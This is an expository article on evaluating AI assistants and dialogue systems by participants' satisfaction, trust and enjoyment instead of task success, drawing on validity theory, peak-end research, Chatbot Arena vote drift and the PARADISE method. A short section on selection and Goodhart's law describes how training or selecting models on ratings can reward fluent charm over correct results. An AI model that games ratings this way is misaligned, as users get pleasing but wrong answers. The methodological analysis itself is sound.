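# Evaluating AI by how participants experienced an interaction rather than by task success

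## What it means to evaluate AI by participants' experience

Evaluators can judge an AI system by what it got done, or they can ask the people who used it how they experienced the interaction. Companies and researchers do both. Banks send short surveys after chats with their support bots, chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and public leaderboards rank language models by users' votes between pairs of unnamed systems. Researchers who study people working or playing with an AI partner ask whether the participants enjoyed it, trusted the partner and felt part of a team. These reports are cheap to collect, and some of the information in them can only come from the participant. Whether they are valid evidence depends on what the evaluator concludes from them.

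Two people could each use a different AI assistant to plan a week in Portugal and end up with equally good plans, with trains that run on the right days and hotels that fit the budget. One assistant might ask at the start how far its user is willing to walk, and that user finishes within ten minutes, pleased. The other might write long drafts that ignore the budget, so its user has to correct it repeatedly and ends up worn out. An evaluator who scores only the plans would rate both sessions the same. Real sessions differ like this, at least in effort. In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) found travel-planning sessions with equal quality scores that differed about seventyfold in the amount of reading and writing they took.

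### Success, experience and use

Task success is whether, or how well, an interaction achieved its intended result, judged independently of the participant's feelings. An evaluator might measure it with a program that checks whether the right flight booking changed in a database, a set of software tests, or an expert with a scoring guide. A participant is a person who took part in the interaction. An experience measure is any score an evaluator builds from participants' reports of what the interaction was like for them.

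Satisfaction is the most common measure of participants' experience. In *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of chatbots and similar systems and found that researchers had set out to evaluate 109 different qualities, satisfaction most often. Satisfaction means a participant's overall judgment that the interaction met their wishes or expectations, so a clumsy system can satisfy someone who expected worse. Researchers measure it almost entirely with surveys, some of which consist of a single question on a scale from 0 to 5. Braggaar and colleagues consider one question too little for a judgment with so many parts, including getting the information, feeling comfortable and not waiting too long.

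Enjoyment is the pleasure a participant took in the interaction, whatever its outcome. Perceived collaboration is a participant's report that they and the system worked well together. Trust, as questionnaires measure it, is a stated willingness to rely on the system, and people can trust a system that does not deserve it. A participant can report one of these without the others, as when a student trusts a strict tutor but does not enjoy the lesson.

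Some formats record very little about a user's reaction. A thumbs up or down gives a yes or no to one answer, and it comes only from users who choose to press the button. A preference vote picks the better of two systems or answers without scoring either, so the winner may only be the less bad of the two. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people send each of their messages to two anonymous models at once, for at least three turns, and then pick a winner or declare a tie on five questions. Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% on the overall winner. Many evidently had a favourite but no view on which model was safer, so an overall vote can't be read as a judgement about safety.

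Engagement is observed use, such as the length of a conversation or the number of return visits. Some researchers treat it as a sign of users' attitudes, but it doesn't include users' own reports of their experience. A long conversation may have worn the user out, and a customer who returns to a support bot may like it or may still be waiting for a refund.

### Participants, outside raters and AI judges

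Many published "user" ratings come from outside raters or AI judges rather than users. An outside rater reads the transcript afterwards, while an AI judge is a language model that scores it according to written instructions. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) separates the first-person perspective of someone who took part in the interaction from the third-party perspective of someone who did not.

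The participant knows what they wanted, including what they never typed, and how tiring it was to get. They often cannot tell whether a promised refund went through or whether a museum opens on Mondays. An outside rater can check those things if the evaluator provides the logs and an answer key. An outside rater or AI judge with only the transcript has neither the participant's private experience nor the facts.

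Outsiders misread other people's experience. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that writers assigned to their own posts with the labels that human readers and language models chose. Agreement beyond chance ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 1 is perfect. For *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), Balepur, Hamada and colleagues interviewed 21 researchers who had used a tool that writes personalised literature reports. AI judges predicting which outputs those users had found satisfactory never did better than always guessing the more common answer. The users also pointed out nine kinds of error that the judges could not detect, such as profiles that overstated the user's expertise.

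*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) compared AI judges with human observers on which of two dialogues the user would find more satisfying. The AI judges agreed with the observers in 59% of ratings, while the observers agreed with each other in only 47%. Neither group took part in the dialogues, so both could misread the user's experience in the same way.

What a rater knows may matter more than whether the rater is human. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), an AI agent played the user and had a full description of what that user needed. Its satisfaction ratings separated successful from failed results better than the ratings of outside annotators and an outside AI judge. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge on customer-service conversations, 40.2% of which had failed. The first kind saw only the conversation and rated how it felt, and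 32.7% of the conversations it approved had failed. The rate fell to 20.0% for the second kind, which also saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the database. They attribute such differences to access to evidence. That is plausible, but the better-informed judge was also told to look for task resolution, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

### Three roles for an experience measure

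An evaluator can use a rating as a proxy for task success, as one component of quality, or as the goal itself. Evidence that supports one of these uses may provide no support for another.

A support department that cannot check every case its bot handles may count a case as solved when the customer gives a high rating. The rating is then a proxy, a stand-in for something harder to measure, and has no importance of its own. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described the same attitude in an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, only whether the block test predicts something the employer does care about. To justify using the ratings this way, the department needs a sample of cases in which somebody independently checked the outcome, and the ratings in that sample have to be higher where the bot solved the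 problem.

Other evaluators count satisfaction as part of what makes a product good. The usability standard ISO 9241-11, which Wolters (2017) quotes in *Useful definitions for Usability and User Experience*, lists satisfaction alongside effectiveness and efficiency. By that standard, the worn-out traveller got a worse assistant, even though the plan was as good. Satisfaction is worth measuring even if it correlates weakly with success, because a survey would add nothing if the two always moved together. The evaluator has to show that the questions cover the relevant parts of the experience (ISO (2018) lists physical, cognitive and emotional responses) and defend the weight given to satisfaction. That weight is a value judgment, since a correlation can't determine how much comfort makes up for a missed train. Few evaluations report both task performance and users' experience. *Measurement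 Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% covered technical performance, 30% included human-centred evaluation, and 15% combined them.

Sometimes the purpose of an interaction is the experience itself. A game partner that people find dull has failed, however well it plays. Its win rate can't show whether people's enjoyment ratings are accurate. That requires evidence that a high rating reflects enjoyment rather than politeness or a habit of rating generously. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) found that users were much more lenient when they gave a score directly than when they answered interview questions, and that the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated. A language model derived the interview scores, so some of the gap may come from its scoring.

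Evaluators can also misidentify the goal. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) generated replies to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. Replies written as a friend more often endorsed the poster's account of events and of who was in the wrong, while replies written as a therapist more often offered another reading. Lay readers rated the two styles similarly helpful. Of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters both identified, a majority of lay readers noticed only 60%. Missing the rest is unimportant if the system is only meant to comfort people, but if it should also help them see their situation more clearly, a helpfulness rating leaves out much of what matters.

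### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a repeated measurement gives the same result. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had crowd workers rate 200 dialogues about films on 18 qualities, with about five workers per dialogue. They split the variance of the ratings into a part that comes from real differences between dialogues (D), a part that comes from some raters being stricter than others (R), and a remainder (E). The reliability of the average of k raters is then

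D / (D + (R + E) / k)

One rater's satisfaction score had a reliability of 0.30, and the average of five raters' scores had a reliability of about 0.69. For how human the recommender seemed, the figures were 0.12 and 0.41. Adding raters reduces R and E but doesn't change D, so averaging improves reliability only slowly when the signal is weak. The workers also gave a dialogue similar marks on most qualities (a halo effect), so their 18 answers held far fewer than 18 separate pieces of information.

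These were outside raters judging dialogues between humans. Participants' ratings add a further difficulty, because nobody can have the same conversation for the first time twice. Two participants who score the same system differently may both be reporting accurately, so not all disagreement between them is error.

A reliable score can still support the wrong conclusion. The American testing standards of 1999, quoted by Lane (2023) in *Validity Evidence for Assessments*, define validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" that a proposed use requires. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, stressed that validity is a property of the meaning of the scores, not of the test. Whether a satisfaction survey is valid therefore depends on what someone wants to infer from it.

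Messick also named two ways an inference can go wrong, both defined in terms of the construct, the abstract quality the evaluator wants to measure. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the measure is too narrow, as when one question has to sum up two weeks of joint work. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the construct affects the score. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives superficial fluency and verbosity as examples.

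The plainest evidence for an interpretation of a rating is that the rating agrees with an outside criterion. Psychologists call this concurrent validity when they measure both at about the same time, and predictive validity when they measure the criterion later, for instance by checking whether a customer who gave five stars had to call again the next week. Bodhwani and colleagues made a concurrent comparison. Three people read 150 transcripts in which simulated customers dealt with AI agents, and rated how satisfying each conversation was. Their ratings were excellent by the usual checks. The three agreed well (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and two AI judges gave scores that correlated with theirs at about 0.85 and 0.83. Yet 57.5% of the conversations they rated satisfying had failed the customer's task, against 57.3% of the whole sample, so the ratings did not help predict success.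 Because the customers were simulated and the raters were outsiders, the study doesn't show how well real customers' own ratings would predict it.

Many experiences, such as felt teamwork, have no adequate criterion against which to check a score. For such cases, Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validation, in which researchers work out what should be true if the score measures the construct, then check the whole pattern. In their example, a test of proneness to anxiety should correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with another anxiety scale, but not with social class. Likewise, a scale of perceived collaboration in a game should rise when the AI partner adapts to the participant's moves, and should fit what participants describe in interviews. If it only follows the game's final score, it probably measures the pleasure of winning.

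Evaluating AI by participants' experience only works if the evaluator has defined what they are measuring. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) observe that machine-learning researchers appear to go straight from a broad background concept to a measuring instrument. They ask for an explicit, systematized concept in between. An evaluator measuring teamwork, for example, would decide whether the word covers coordination, liking or shared credit before writing any questions.

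### What selection does to a score

Evidence of validity comes from a particular set of systems, and a score that is informative about them may stop being informative once developers use it to choose between new ones. A simplified model shows why. Suppose that a rating is the sum of success and charm, where charm stands for everything that pleases raters and is unrelated to success. If s and p are the standard deviations of success and charm across the systems, the correlation between rating and success is

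s / √(s² + p²)

When the systems differ three times as much in success as in charm, the correlation between survey ratings and success is 0.95. Among only the strong systems, whose success varies a third as much as their charm, the correlation falls to 0.32, even though the survey is the same.

Bodhwani and colleagues found something similar with their better-informed AI judge. Across 25 agents of very different ability, its ranking closely matched the ranking by actual success (a correlation of 0.94). When two agents' success rates were far apart, it preferred the worse one less than 1% of the time. When the rates differed by less than 0.1, it preferred the worse one in 31% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Developers deciding which version to release are mostly comparing agents with similar success rates.

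Developers can also raise charm directly once they know that it counts. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Bodhwani and colleagues infer this danger from earlier work and did not optimise an agent against the score themselves. It can arise without bad intentions. A team that releases the best-rated of fifty versions is selecting for charm as well as success, and a team that trains a model on the ratings does so at every training step. Where enjoyment is the goal, developers want to select for what people enjoy, but selecting by score can still favour versions that people rate more highly without enjoying them more.

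## How an interaction becomes a rating

A participant who rates a chatbot has to notice what it did, remember it by the time the survey appears, compare it with what they expected, and turn that comparison into an answer to the survey question. Errors can occur at each step. Some differ from person to person, and averaging many ratings reduces their effect. Others push nearly everyone's ratings in the same direction, so adding participants doesn't remove them.

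### What participants notice

Participants can only mark a system down for faults they notice. Suppose one support bot gives 20 wrong answers in 100, and customers spot 15 of them because the bot contradicts itself. Another gives 25 wrong answers in 100, but customers spot only 5 because its prose is fluent and plausible. The second bot will probably get better ratings even though it makes more mistakes. People also tend to consult an assistant about things they don't know, where they are least able to spot errors. The lay readers studied by Chi and colleagues missed many of the endorsements that clinically trained raters found, even though they had the whole text in front of them.

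Participants sometimes rate the accuracy of a computer's marking when they have no means of checking it. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, used a deception from an older experiment on politeness. A computer taught 132 people 20 facts about American culture, supposedly chosen to suit what each of them already knew, then gave them a 12-question test and told them they had got eight questions right. In fact, everyone saw the same facts in the same order, and the questions had no objectively correct answers. The participants then rated the computer on adjectives such as "competent", "accurate" and "fair".

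Real differences between systems can be hard to see in the ratings. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot's responses about equally appropriate whether or not it personalised them. They may not have noticed the personalisation, or they may have noticed and not cared, but the ratings don't show which.

### What they remember

Most surveys come at the end of a session, so participants rate their memory of it. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) showed how much such a memory can differ from the experience in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. In one trial, 32 students held one hand in painfully cold water (14 °C) for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters warmed the water by about one degree. When the students had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32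 picked the longer one, even though it added 30 seconds of milder discomfort to the same 60 seconds of pain.

The explanation is that people judge an episode largely by its worst moment and its last one, a pattern known as the peak-end rule. Consistent with this, 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell in the last half-minute chose the longer trial, while the 11 who felt little or no relief split almost evenly. On average, the students judged correctly which trial was longer, but this had little bearing on their choice.

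Kahneman and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people judged someone else's bad experience from a series of discomfort scores, one for every five minutes. They judged 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The longer series has more total discomfort (19 versus 15), but the average of its peak and end is lower (6 versus 8). In a study of colonoscopies that lasted 4 to 69 minutes, the length of the procedure had no significant effect on how bad patients later said it was.

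The peak-end rule has held up fairly well. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) pooled 174 effect sizes in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and people's later evaluations. Duration had essentially no effect, so a rating given afterwards is a poor guide to how long the experience lasted. But the plain average of all the moments predicted the evaluations about as well as the peak and the end did, so the rating can still be a decent guide to how the typical moment felt.

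It is less clear how well the peak-end rule carries over to chats with an assistant, most of which are more like everyday events than like a medical procedure such as a colonoscopy. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes a study of three national samples in which people largely ignored the end of a day when they judged the day as a whole. The same paper cites evidence that the influence of peaks and endings weakens between three and seven weeks after an event, which is long after a survey given straight after a chat.

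There is less direct evidence from dialogues, but it supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), a successful suggestion in the system's final turn affected the overall impression more than the earlier turns did. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that the early and late parts of a conversation had extra influence on how happy people felt afterwards. *Mental effort and discomfort* found that, for a demanding mental task, the peak, the end and the average each helped predict how much effort people remembered, but the total did not. A satisfaction survey may therefore miss the large differences in reading and writing that Imai and colleagues found between travel-planning sessions, so an evaluator who cares about total effort should count it from the logs.

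### What they compare it with

Participants also judge what they remember against a standard. According to expectation-confirmation theory, satisfaction depends on how a product's performance compares with what the user expected, and falling short of expectations affects satisfaction more than exceeding them. In adaptation-level theory, an older idea, the standard comes from everything similar a person has experienced. If so, a better assistant from one company could make people less satisfied with another company's assistant, even if the second assistant hasn't changed.

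*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tests whether people's standards for AI have risen, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by visitors' choices between them. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad" before the site reveals the names. The study covers 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models with fixed versions, either dated releases that the vendor offers as unchanging or open models whose weights the developer published once. The votes date from May 2023 to August 2024, so they record reactions to much weaker models than today's, and standards may have risen faster or slower since.

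The analysis uses a simple threshold model. A voter sees two answers of perceived quality q_a and q_b, and has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter chooses "both are bad" when

max(q_a, q_b) < r

and otherwise picks the better answer. Take a voter who perceives the answers as a 5 and a 6. With a threshold of 5.5 they vote for the 6, and with a threshold of 6.5 they reject both, although they still think the 6 is better. Rejections of an unchanged pair can therefore rise because voters raise their threshold. They can also rise because voters read more closely and find more flaws, or because the answers themselves have got worse, for instance if people now ask harder questions. Chen and colleagues call voters pickier if their threshold or their scrutiny has gone up.

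For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-to-late 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The share of votes for one of the two answers fell by about as much, while the share of ties stayed level.

The order of the models barely changed. In 2024, when voters cast 92% of these votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes changed by 0.00 points a month, while rejections rose by 1.91 points a month. The stronger model's share had fallen in the first months after May 2023, but those months had few votes and only a small set of early models. Research on comparative judgment predicts a stable order, because someone who sees two answers side by side doesn't need a remembered standard to choose between them. The threshold model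 alone doesn't predict this, because a higher threshold changes which comparisons still end in a decisive vote.

Chen and colleagues then tried to make the rise go away by holding other possible causes constant.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Rise per month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Different or harder prompts | Same language, code and maths flags, and difficulty tags | 1.63 |
| Different or harder prompts | Easy English prompts with one message only | 1.30 |
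| Changes in how companies run the models | Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Only trends between one edit of the voting page and the next | 1.03 |
| A different crowd of voters | Each voter against their own earlier votes | 1.90 |

Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Seeing a strong model in one vote did not make people harsher in the next, which suggests that their standards rise slowly.

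The analysis is weakest on prompts, because the data contain no prompt text. Under a common assumption about how much prompts could explain in total, unrecorded prompt features would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to account for the trend. Under a looser assumption, they would have to matter only 2.7 times as much, which is less reassuring. The data also identify voters only by network address, so one "voter" could be a whole office. Still, the rise persists on easy prompts, within the same address and among newcomers, which is hard to explain without a change in the people.

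Why they changed is less certain. The study has no record of which other AI systems each voter had used. The average strength of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would explain the change equally well. The votes also don't show whether voters had a higher threshold or were reading more closely.

Ratings can rise or fall over time, so an evaluator can't correct for drift by assuming its direction. In *Tailored to you*, people rated a chatbot as slightly more competent with each session, whether or not it was personalised. They were returning to the same chatbot and may have learned how to get better answers from it, whereas the Arena voters didn't know which models they were judging. Heyselaar cites a three-week study in which people found a chatbot companion less likable after each conversation.

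### Frozen reference models

An evaluator can measure the drift on something that hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues did this for 18 frequently judged models. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift in rejections using only pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that shift from the model's own figures. The average rise in rejections fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. After the correction, three models appeared to be getting significantly worse, down from 17, and one appeared to be getting better.

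A company could do the same by keeping an old model, unchanged, in its surveys. Suppose users reject 20% of its assistant's answers in January and 27% in July, while their rejection rate for the old model rises from 25% to 31%. Then six of the seven points of increase are probably due to changes in the users, and one to changes in the assistant.

The frozen model still has to answer new prompts, so a stored set of prompts and answers is a stricter reference. The correction can also remove a real drop in satisfaction. If people now need more from an assistant than they did in January, they really are less satisfied, and the uncorrected 27% is accurate. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both figures.

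### Who asks, and how

People tend to be kinder about an interviewer's performance when that interviewer asks than when somebody else does. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether this also happens with machines. Thirty people did a task with a text-based computer and then evaluated it on the same computer, on an identical one elsewhere, or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer were more positive, and their answers varied less. Another 30 people did the same with computers that spoke. According to Nass's later account in Communications of the ACM, the participants were expert users who adamantly denied being polite to a machine.

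These groups were tiny, and two later experiments did not reproduce the effect. When Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people, the average evaluation was 5.7 on both the same computer and the other one, compared with 5.6 and 4.5 in the original. A robot experiment by Leichtmann and Nitsch in 2020 also failed to support the prediction of Nass and colleagues. One possible explanation is that people are only polite to technology that is new to them. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* found no such social responses among adults under 30, but did find them in people aged about 43 to 51. Heyselaar also mentions the possibility that participants now assume all computers share data and so were polite to both.

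A chatbot has far more social cues than a 1990s desktop computer, and *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that people will therefore treat it as a social partner, though it does not test this. It is an open question whether a chatbot that asks "How did I do?" gets inflated ratings, but evaluators can easily guard against this by asking for the rating on a separate page, in their own name.

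### Questionnaires, single ratings and pairwise choices

A questionnaire has many items, so misreading one matters less, but the items may not measure the different qualities they name. In *User Experience of Alexa when Controlling Music* (Brüggemeier, Breiter and colleagues, 2020), people asked Amazon's voice assistant for a song, an artist, a playlist and a genre, then filled in four established questionnaires of between 10 and 34 items. One measures usability, roughly how easy a product is to use. The other three are meant to measure user experience, which is broader and can include how stimulating or annoying the product is.

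Scores on all four questionnaires rose and fell together among the 24 people in the analysis. Psychologists call this convergent validity, and it is expected of questionnaires meant to measure related things. The researchers also tested for discriminant validity, which means that measures of different things correlate less. In this case, the experience questionnaires should correlate more strongly with each other than with the usability questionnaire. The researchers found no significant difference, but the largest gap they tested was between correlations of 0.80 and 0.61, and they calculated that they would have needed 37 people to have a good chance of detecting it. The study therefore leaves open whether the questionnaires separate experience from usability. Playing music is also such a simple task that ease of use may be most of the experience.

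Participants thought the longest of the four questionnaires represented their experience best, but some found it tiring, and tired participants may answer carelessly. Two participants remarked that none of the questionnaires captured whether Alexa had understood them, a surprising omission when evaluating a voice assistant.

Rating one system at a time is quicker than choosing between two, but people use the scale differently, and the first system they see can affect their scores for later ones. Choosing between two systems avoids much of this. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five methods of having crowd workers judge chatbots. The methods differed in whether workers rated one bot or chose between two, and whether they did so after each reply or for a whole conversation. No method was best in every case. Choosing between replies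 worked well when one bot's replies clearly suited the conversation better. Choosing between whole conversations was better at revealing patterns that build up over several turns, such as the usual length of replies. Single ratings worked well when the bots were alike except for a small difference in quality, such as two sizes of the same model.

When the workers chose between whole conversations, they were outside raters rather than participants, because they were reading transcripts of chats that other people or two bots had held. When they answered "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", they were also predicting what they would prefer rather than reporting what they had experienced.

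Choices also don't show whether either answer was good, and in the Arena data that was the part of the judgment that changed. Chen and colleagues suggest asking, for every comparison, which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. This seems to be the best available format for comparing systems over time. To find out why people disliked a system, an evaluator still needs a questionnaire or an interview.

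### How noise hides a relationship

Even without any of these biases, ratings contain random error, and random error makes the link between ratings and anything else look weaker than it is. Test theory has a standard formula for this:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the outcome)

Suppose that satisfaction and task success truly correlate at 0.6. The satisfaction score comes from a single question with a reliability of 0.5, and experts grade the results with a reliability of 0.8. The evaluator will then see a correlation of about

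0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6 × 0.63 = 0.38

Success accounts for 36% of the differences in satisfaction, but the observed correlation of 0.38 would suggest only about 14%. Surveying ten times as many people would only make the estimate of 0.38 more precise. If more questions raised the reliability of the satisfaction score to 0.8, the observed correlation would rise to 0.48.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the true correlation from the observed one, which shows how much of a weak result could be due to noise. With the original reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.05 implies a true one of about 0.08. Noise is also a poor explanation for why satisfaction ratings failed to predict success in the study by Bodhwani and colleagues, because their three raters agreed well.

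All of this holds only if the errors in the two measures are unrelated. When the same person supplies both, a good mood or a habit of giving high ratings raises both scores, and the observed correlation can be higher than the true one. The Alexa users filled in all four questionnaires in one sitting, and Brüggemeier and colleagues acknowledge that this may have increased the correlations between the questionnaires.

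## What dialogue research learned about user ratings

Since the 1990s, researchers who build dialogue systems (programs that hold a spoken or written conversation) have often collected users' ratings together with logs of the same conversations. This lets them check which events go with a high rating. These checks have worked much better for systems that do a task, such as finding a train, than for systems that only chat.

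### How PARADISE works

The best-known method is *PARADISE*, which Walker, Litman and colleagues published in 1997. They wanted to settle a comparison between two Italian train-timetable systems. Agent A checked what it had heard before moving on ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"), while Agent B put its understanding into the next question and left the caller to object. Agent A completed more calls successfully, but its calls took about twice as long, and the researchers who had run the comparison couldn't tell whether the extra success was worth the extra time. PARADISE uses callers' satisfaction ratings to set how much success and call length should each count.

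The evaluator first lists the information that the caller and the system have to exchange.

| Item | Possible values | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Departure city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | System |
| Arrival city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | System |
| Part of the day | Morning, evening | System |
| Departure time | 6 am, 8 am, 6 pm, 8 pm | Caller |

Each test scenario has one correct value per row, for example Torino, Milano, evening and 8 pm. The table leaves out how the user and the system arrive at those values, so the evaluator can compare systems that run a conversation in very different ways.

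Task success is the match between the values exchanged by the end of the dialogue and the correct ones. PARADISE measures it with kappa, a statistic that corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of values that match, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. In the paper's example, each agent handles 100 dialogues with four values each, or 400 values. Agent A gets 318 of them right (0.795) and Agent B gets 236 right (0.59). The evaluator estimates chance by squaring each value's share of the 400 correct answers and adding up the squares, which gives 0.079 for both agents. The results are

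Agent A: (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777

Agent B: (0.59 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.555

Correcting for chance is meant to make systems with different tasks comparable, because lucky matches are more common when there are fewer possible values. These two figures are somewhat generous, as Walker and colleagues note, because they count all 14 values as possible answers to every question, even though people rarely answer "evening" when asked for a city. For the departure city alone, chance agreement is 0.265 and Agent A's kappa is 0.70.

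A misunderstanding that the caller corrects counts as a cost and doesn't lower kappa. A cost can be anything the evaluator wants less of. Both sample dialogues end with the 8 pm train from Torino, but Agent A's takes 23 utterances and Agent B's takes 10. Ten of the utterances in Agent A's dialogue are repairs, meaning they go into sorting out a misunderstanding. Agent B's dialogue has only one such utterance, and it counts as half a repair because the caller gives the time of day as well as correcting the city.

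The last step combines success and costs in one score:

Performance = α × N(κ) − w₁ × N(c₁) − w₂ × N(c₂) − …

N expresses each quantity as a number of standard deviations above or below its average, so that kappa and a count of utterances are on the same scale. Multiple linear regression finds the weights α and w that best reproduce the callers' satisfaction ratings.

The paper illustrates this with 16 imaginary callers, eight for each agent. Their satisfaction ratings run from 1 to 6 and average 2.0 for Agent A and 3.5 for Agent B. The regression gives kappa a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, and together they account for 92% of the variance in satisfaction. The number of utterances drops out because it rises and falls almost exactly with the number of repairs (a correlation of 0.91). Agent A is 0.24 standard deviations above average on kappa but 0.69 above average on repairs,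 so its score is

0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44

Agent B scores +0.44, although the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It makes more mistakes but comes out ahead because it spends less of the callers' time on repairs. All the data are hypothetical, and only the pattern of errors loosely follows the Italian comparison, so the example illustrates the method but isn't evidence of what real callers value.

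Once an evaluator has the weights, they can predict satisfaction with new dialogues without surveying the users. They can also score part of a dialogue, such as the exchange that corrects a misheard city. Both uses assume the weights hold outside the dialogues used to estimate them.

### Weights from real callers

Litman and Pan, in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, applied PARADISE to TOOT, a telephone system for American train schedules. Twenty technical summer employees at AT&T each did four tasks, such as finding a Saturday morning train from Baltimore to Chicago. After each call they wrote down the train they had found and answered eight questions about the system. The sum of the answers, from 8 to 40, was their satisfaction score. The fitted equation was

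Satisfaction = 0.45 × N(speech recognition) + 0.33 × N(task success) − 0.14 × N(elapsed time)

and it explained 55% of the variance. Many researchers at the time assumed that efficiency was central, but these callers' ratings depended much more on whether TOOT understood them and found the right train than on how long it took.

The weights also depend on the questionnaire. Its eight questions covered whether the system had understood what the caller said and how easy it had been to find the schedule, among other things, so the score was bound to rise somewhat with speech recognition and task success. With more questions about pace, elapsed time might have had a larger weight.

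TOOT's satisfaction scores and success rates were both higher among callers who could tell it to change its approach, for instance to ask one specific question at a time. These callers, half of the total, found the right train in 80% of calls, compared with 55% for the others, and their average satisfaction was 31.6 compared with 26.7.

*Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) reports a follow-up study from 2000 on how well the weights carry over to other systems and users. The study used 544 dialogues and three systems: an email reader, a voice-dialling service and TOOT.

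| Model fitted on | Model tested on | Variance in satisfaction explained |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of all dialogues | The other 10% | 50% |
| Email reader | TOOT | 55% |
| Email reader | Voice dialling | 36% |
| Novice users | Experienced users of voice dialling | 4% |

The model transferred fairly well from one system to another, but it failed almost completely with experienced users. Those users may care about different things, or their calls may have gone so smoothly that their ratings hardly differed, which would leave little variation for the model to explain.

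A larger test used 1,242 phone dialogues with eight travel-booking systems from a US research programme. In *Automatic Evaluation*, Hastie, Prasad and Walker predicted user satisfaction using only measures that a computer could extract from the logs. Their model explained 37.6% of the variance in satisfaction for 248 dialogues that they had held back. Users were less satisfied after complex trips with several flights, a hotel and a car than after simpler ones. A system that happened to get harder requests would therefore receive lower ratings than an equally good system that got easier ones.

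### Whether satisfaction is the right yardstick

PARADISE uses satisfaction as an indicator of usability, an assumption its regression can't test. Callers who can't tell that a departure time is wrong will rate the call as highly as one that gave the right time. The regression then gives task success a weight near zero, and a system that gives many wrong times can get an excellent performance score. Fitting the ratings more closely wouldn't fix this, because the ratings reflect the callers' mistake.

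Dybkjær and Bernsen warn in *Usability Evaluation in Spoken Language Dialogue Systems* that test users can be more indifferent to a poor system, or more positive about it, than people who have something to lose. Deriu and colleagues note that laboratory users sometimes forget the goal the experimenter gave them and so misjudge whether they reached it. They also note that when feedback is optional, ratings probably lean towards the conversations that went well.

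PARADISE's regression can be defended as a way to find out what satisfaction consists of. The evaluator measures task success separately, so a weight near zero on success shows that the ratings don't follow it, which a plain average of the ratings can't show. This doesn't justify ranking systems by the resulting score, because the score is fitted to the callers' ratings and misses whatever the callers overlooked.

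Task success is also an incomplete measure. Walker and colleagues concede that kappa scores all correct trains the same, even if one is an express and another is a local. A caller's rating might reflect the difference. Fellows, Ihshaish and colleagues (2021), in *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, argue that developers who concentrate on resolving the task can build systems that resolve it but still frustrate users. They compare this to a human adviser who solves the problem but is rude.

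### Rating each exchange

A single rating at the end doesn't show where a conversation went wrong. Ratings after every turn would, but giving them is demanding for callers who are also trying to find a bus. Deriu and colleagues describe a measure called Interaction Quality, for which Schmitt and Ultes had several experts rate recorded dialogues after each exchange and took the median of their ratings.

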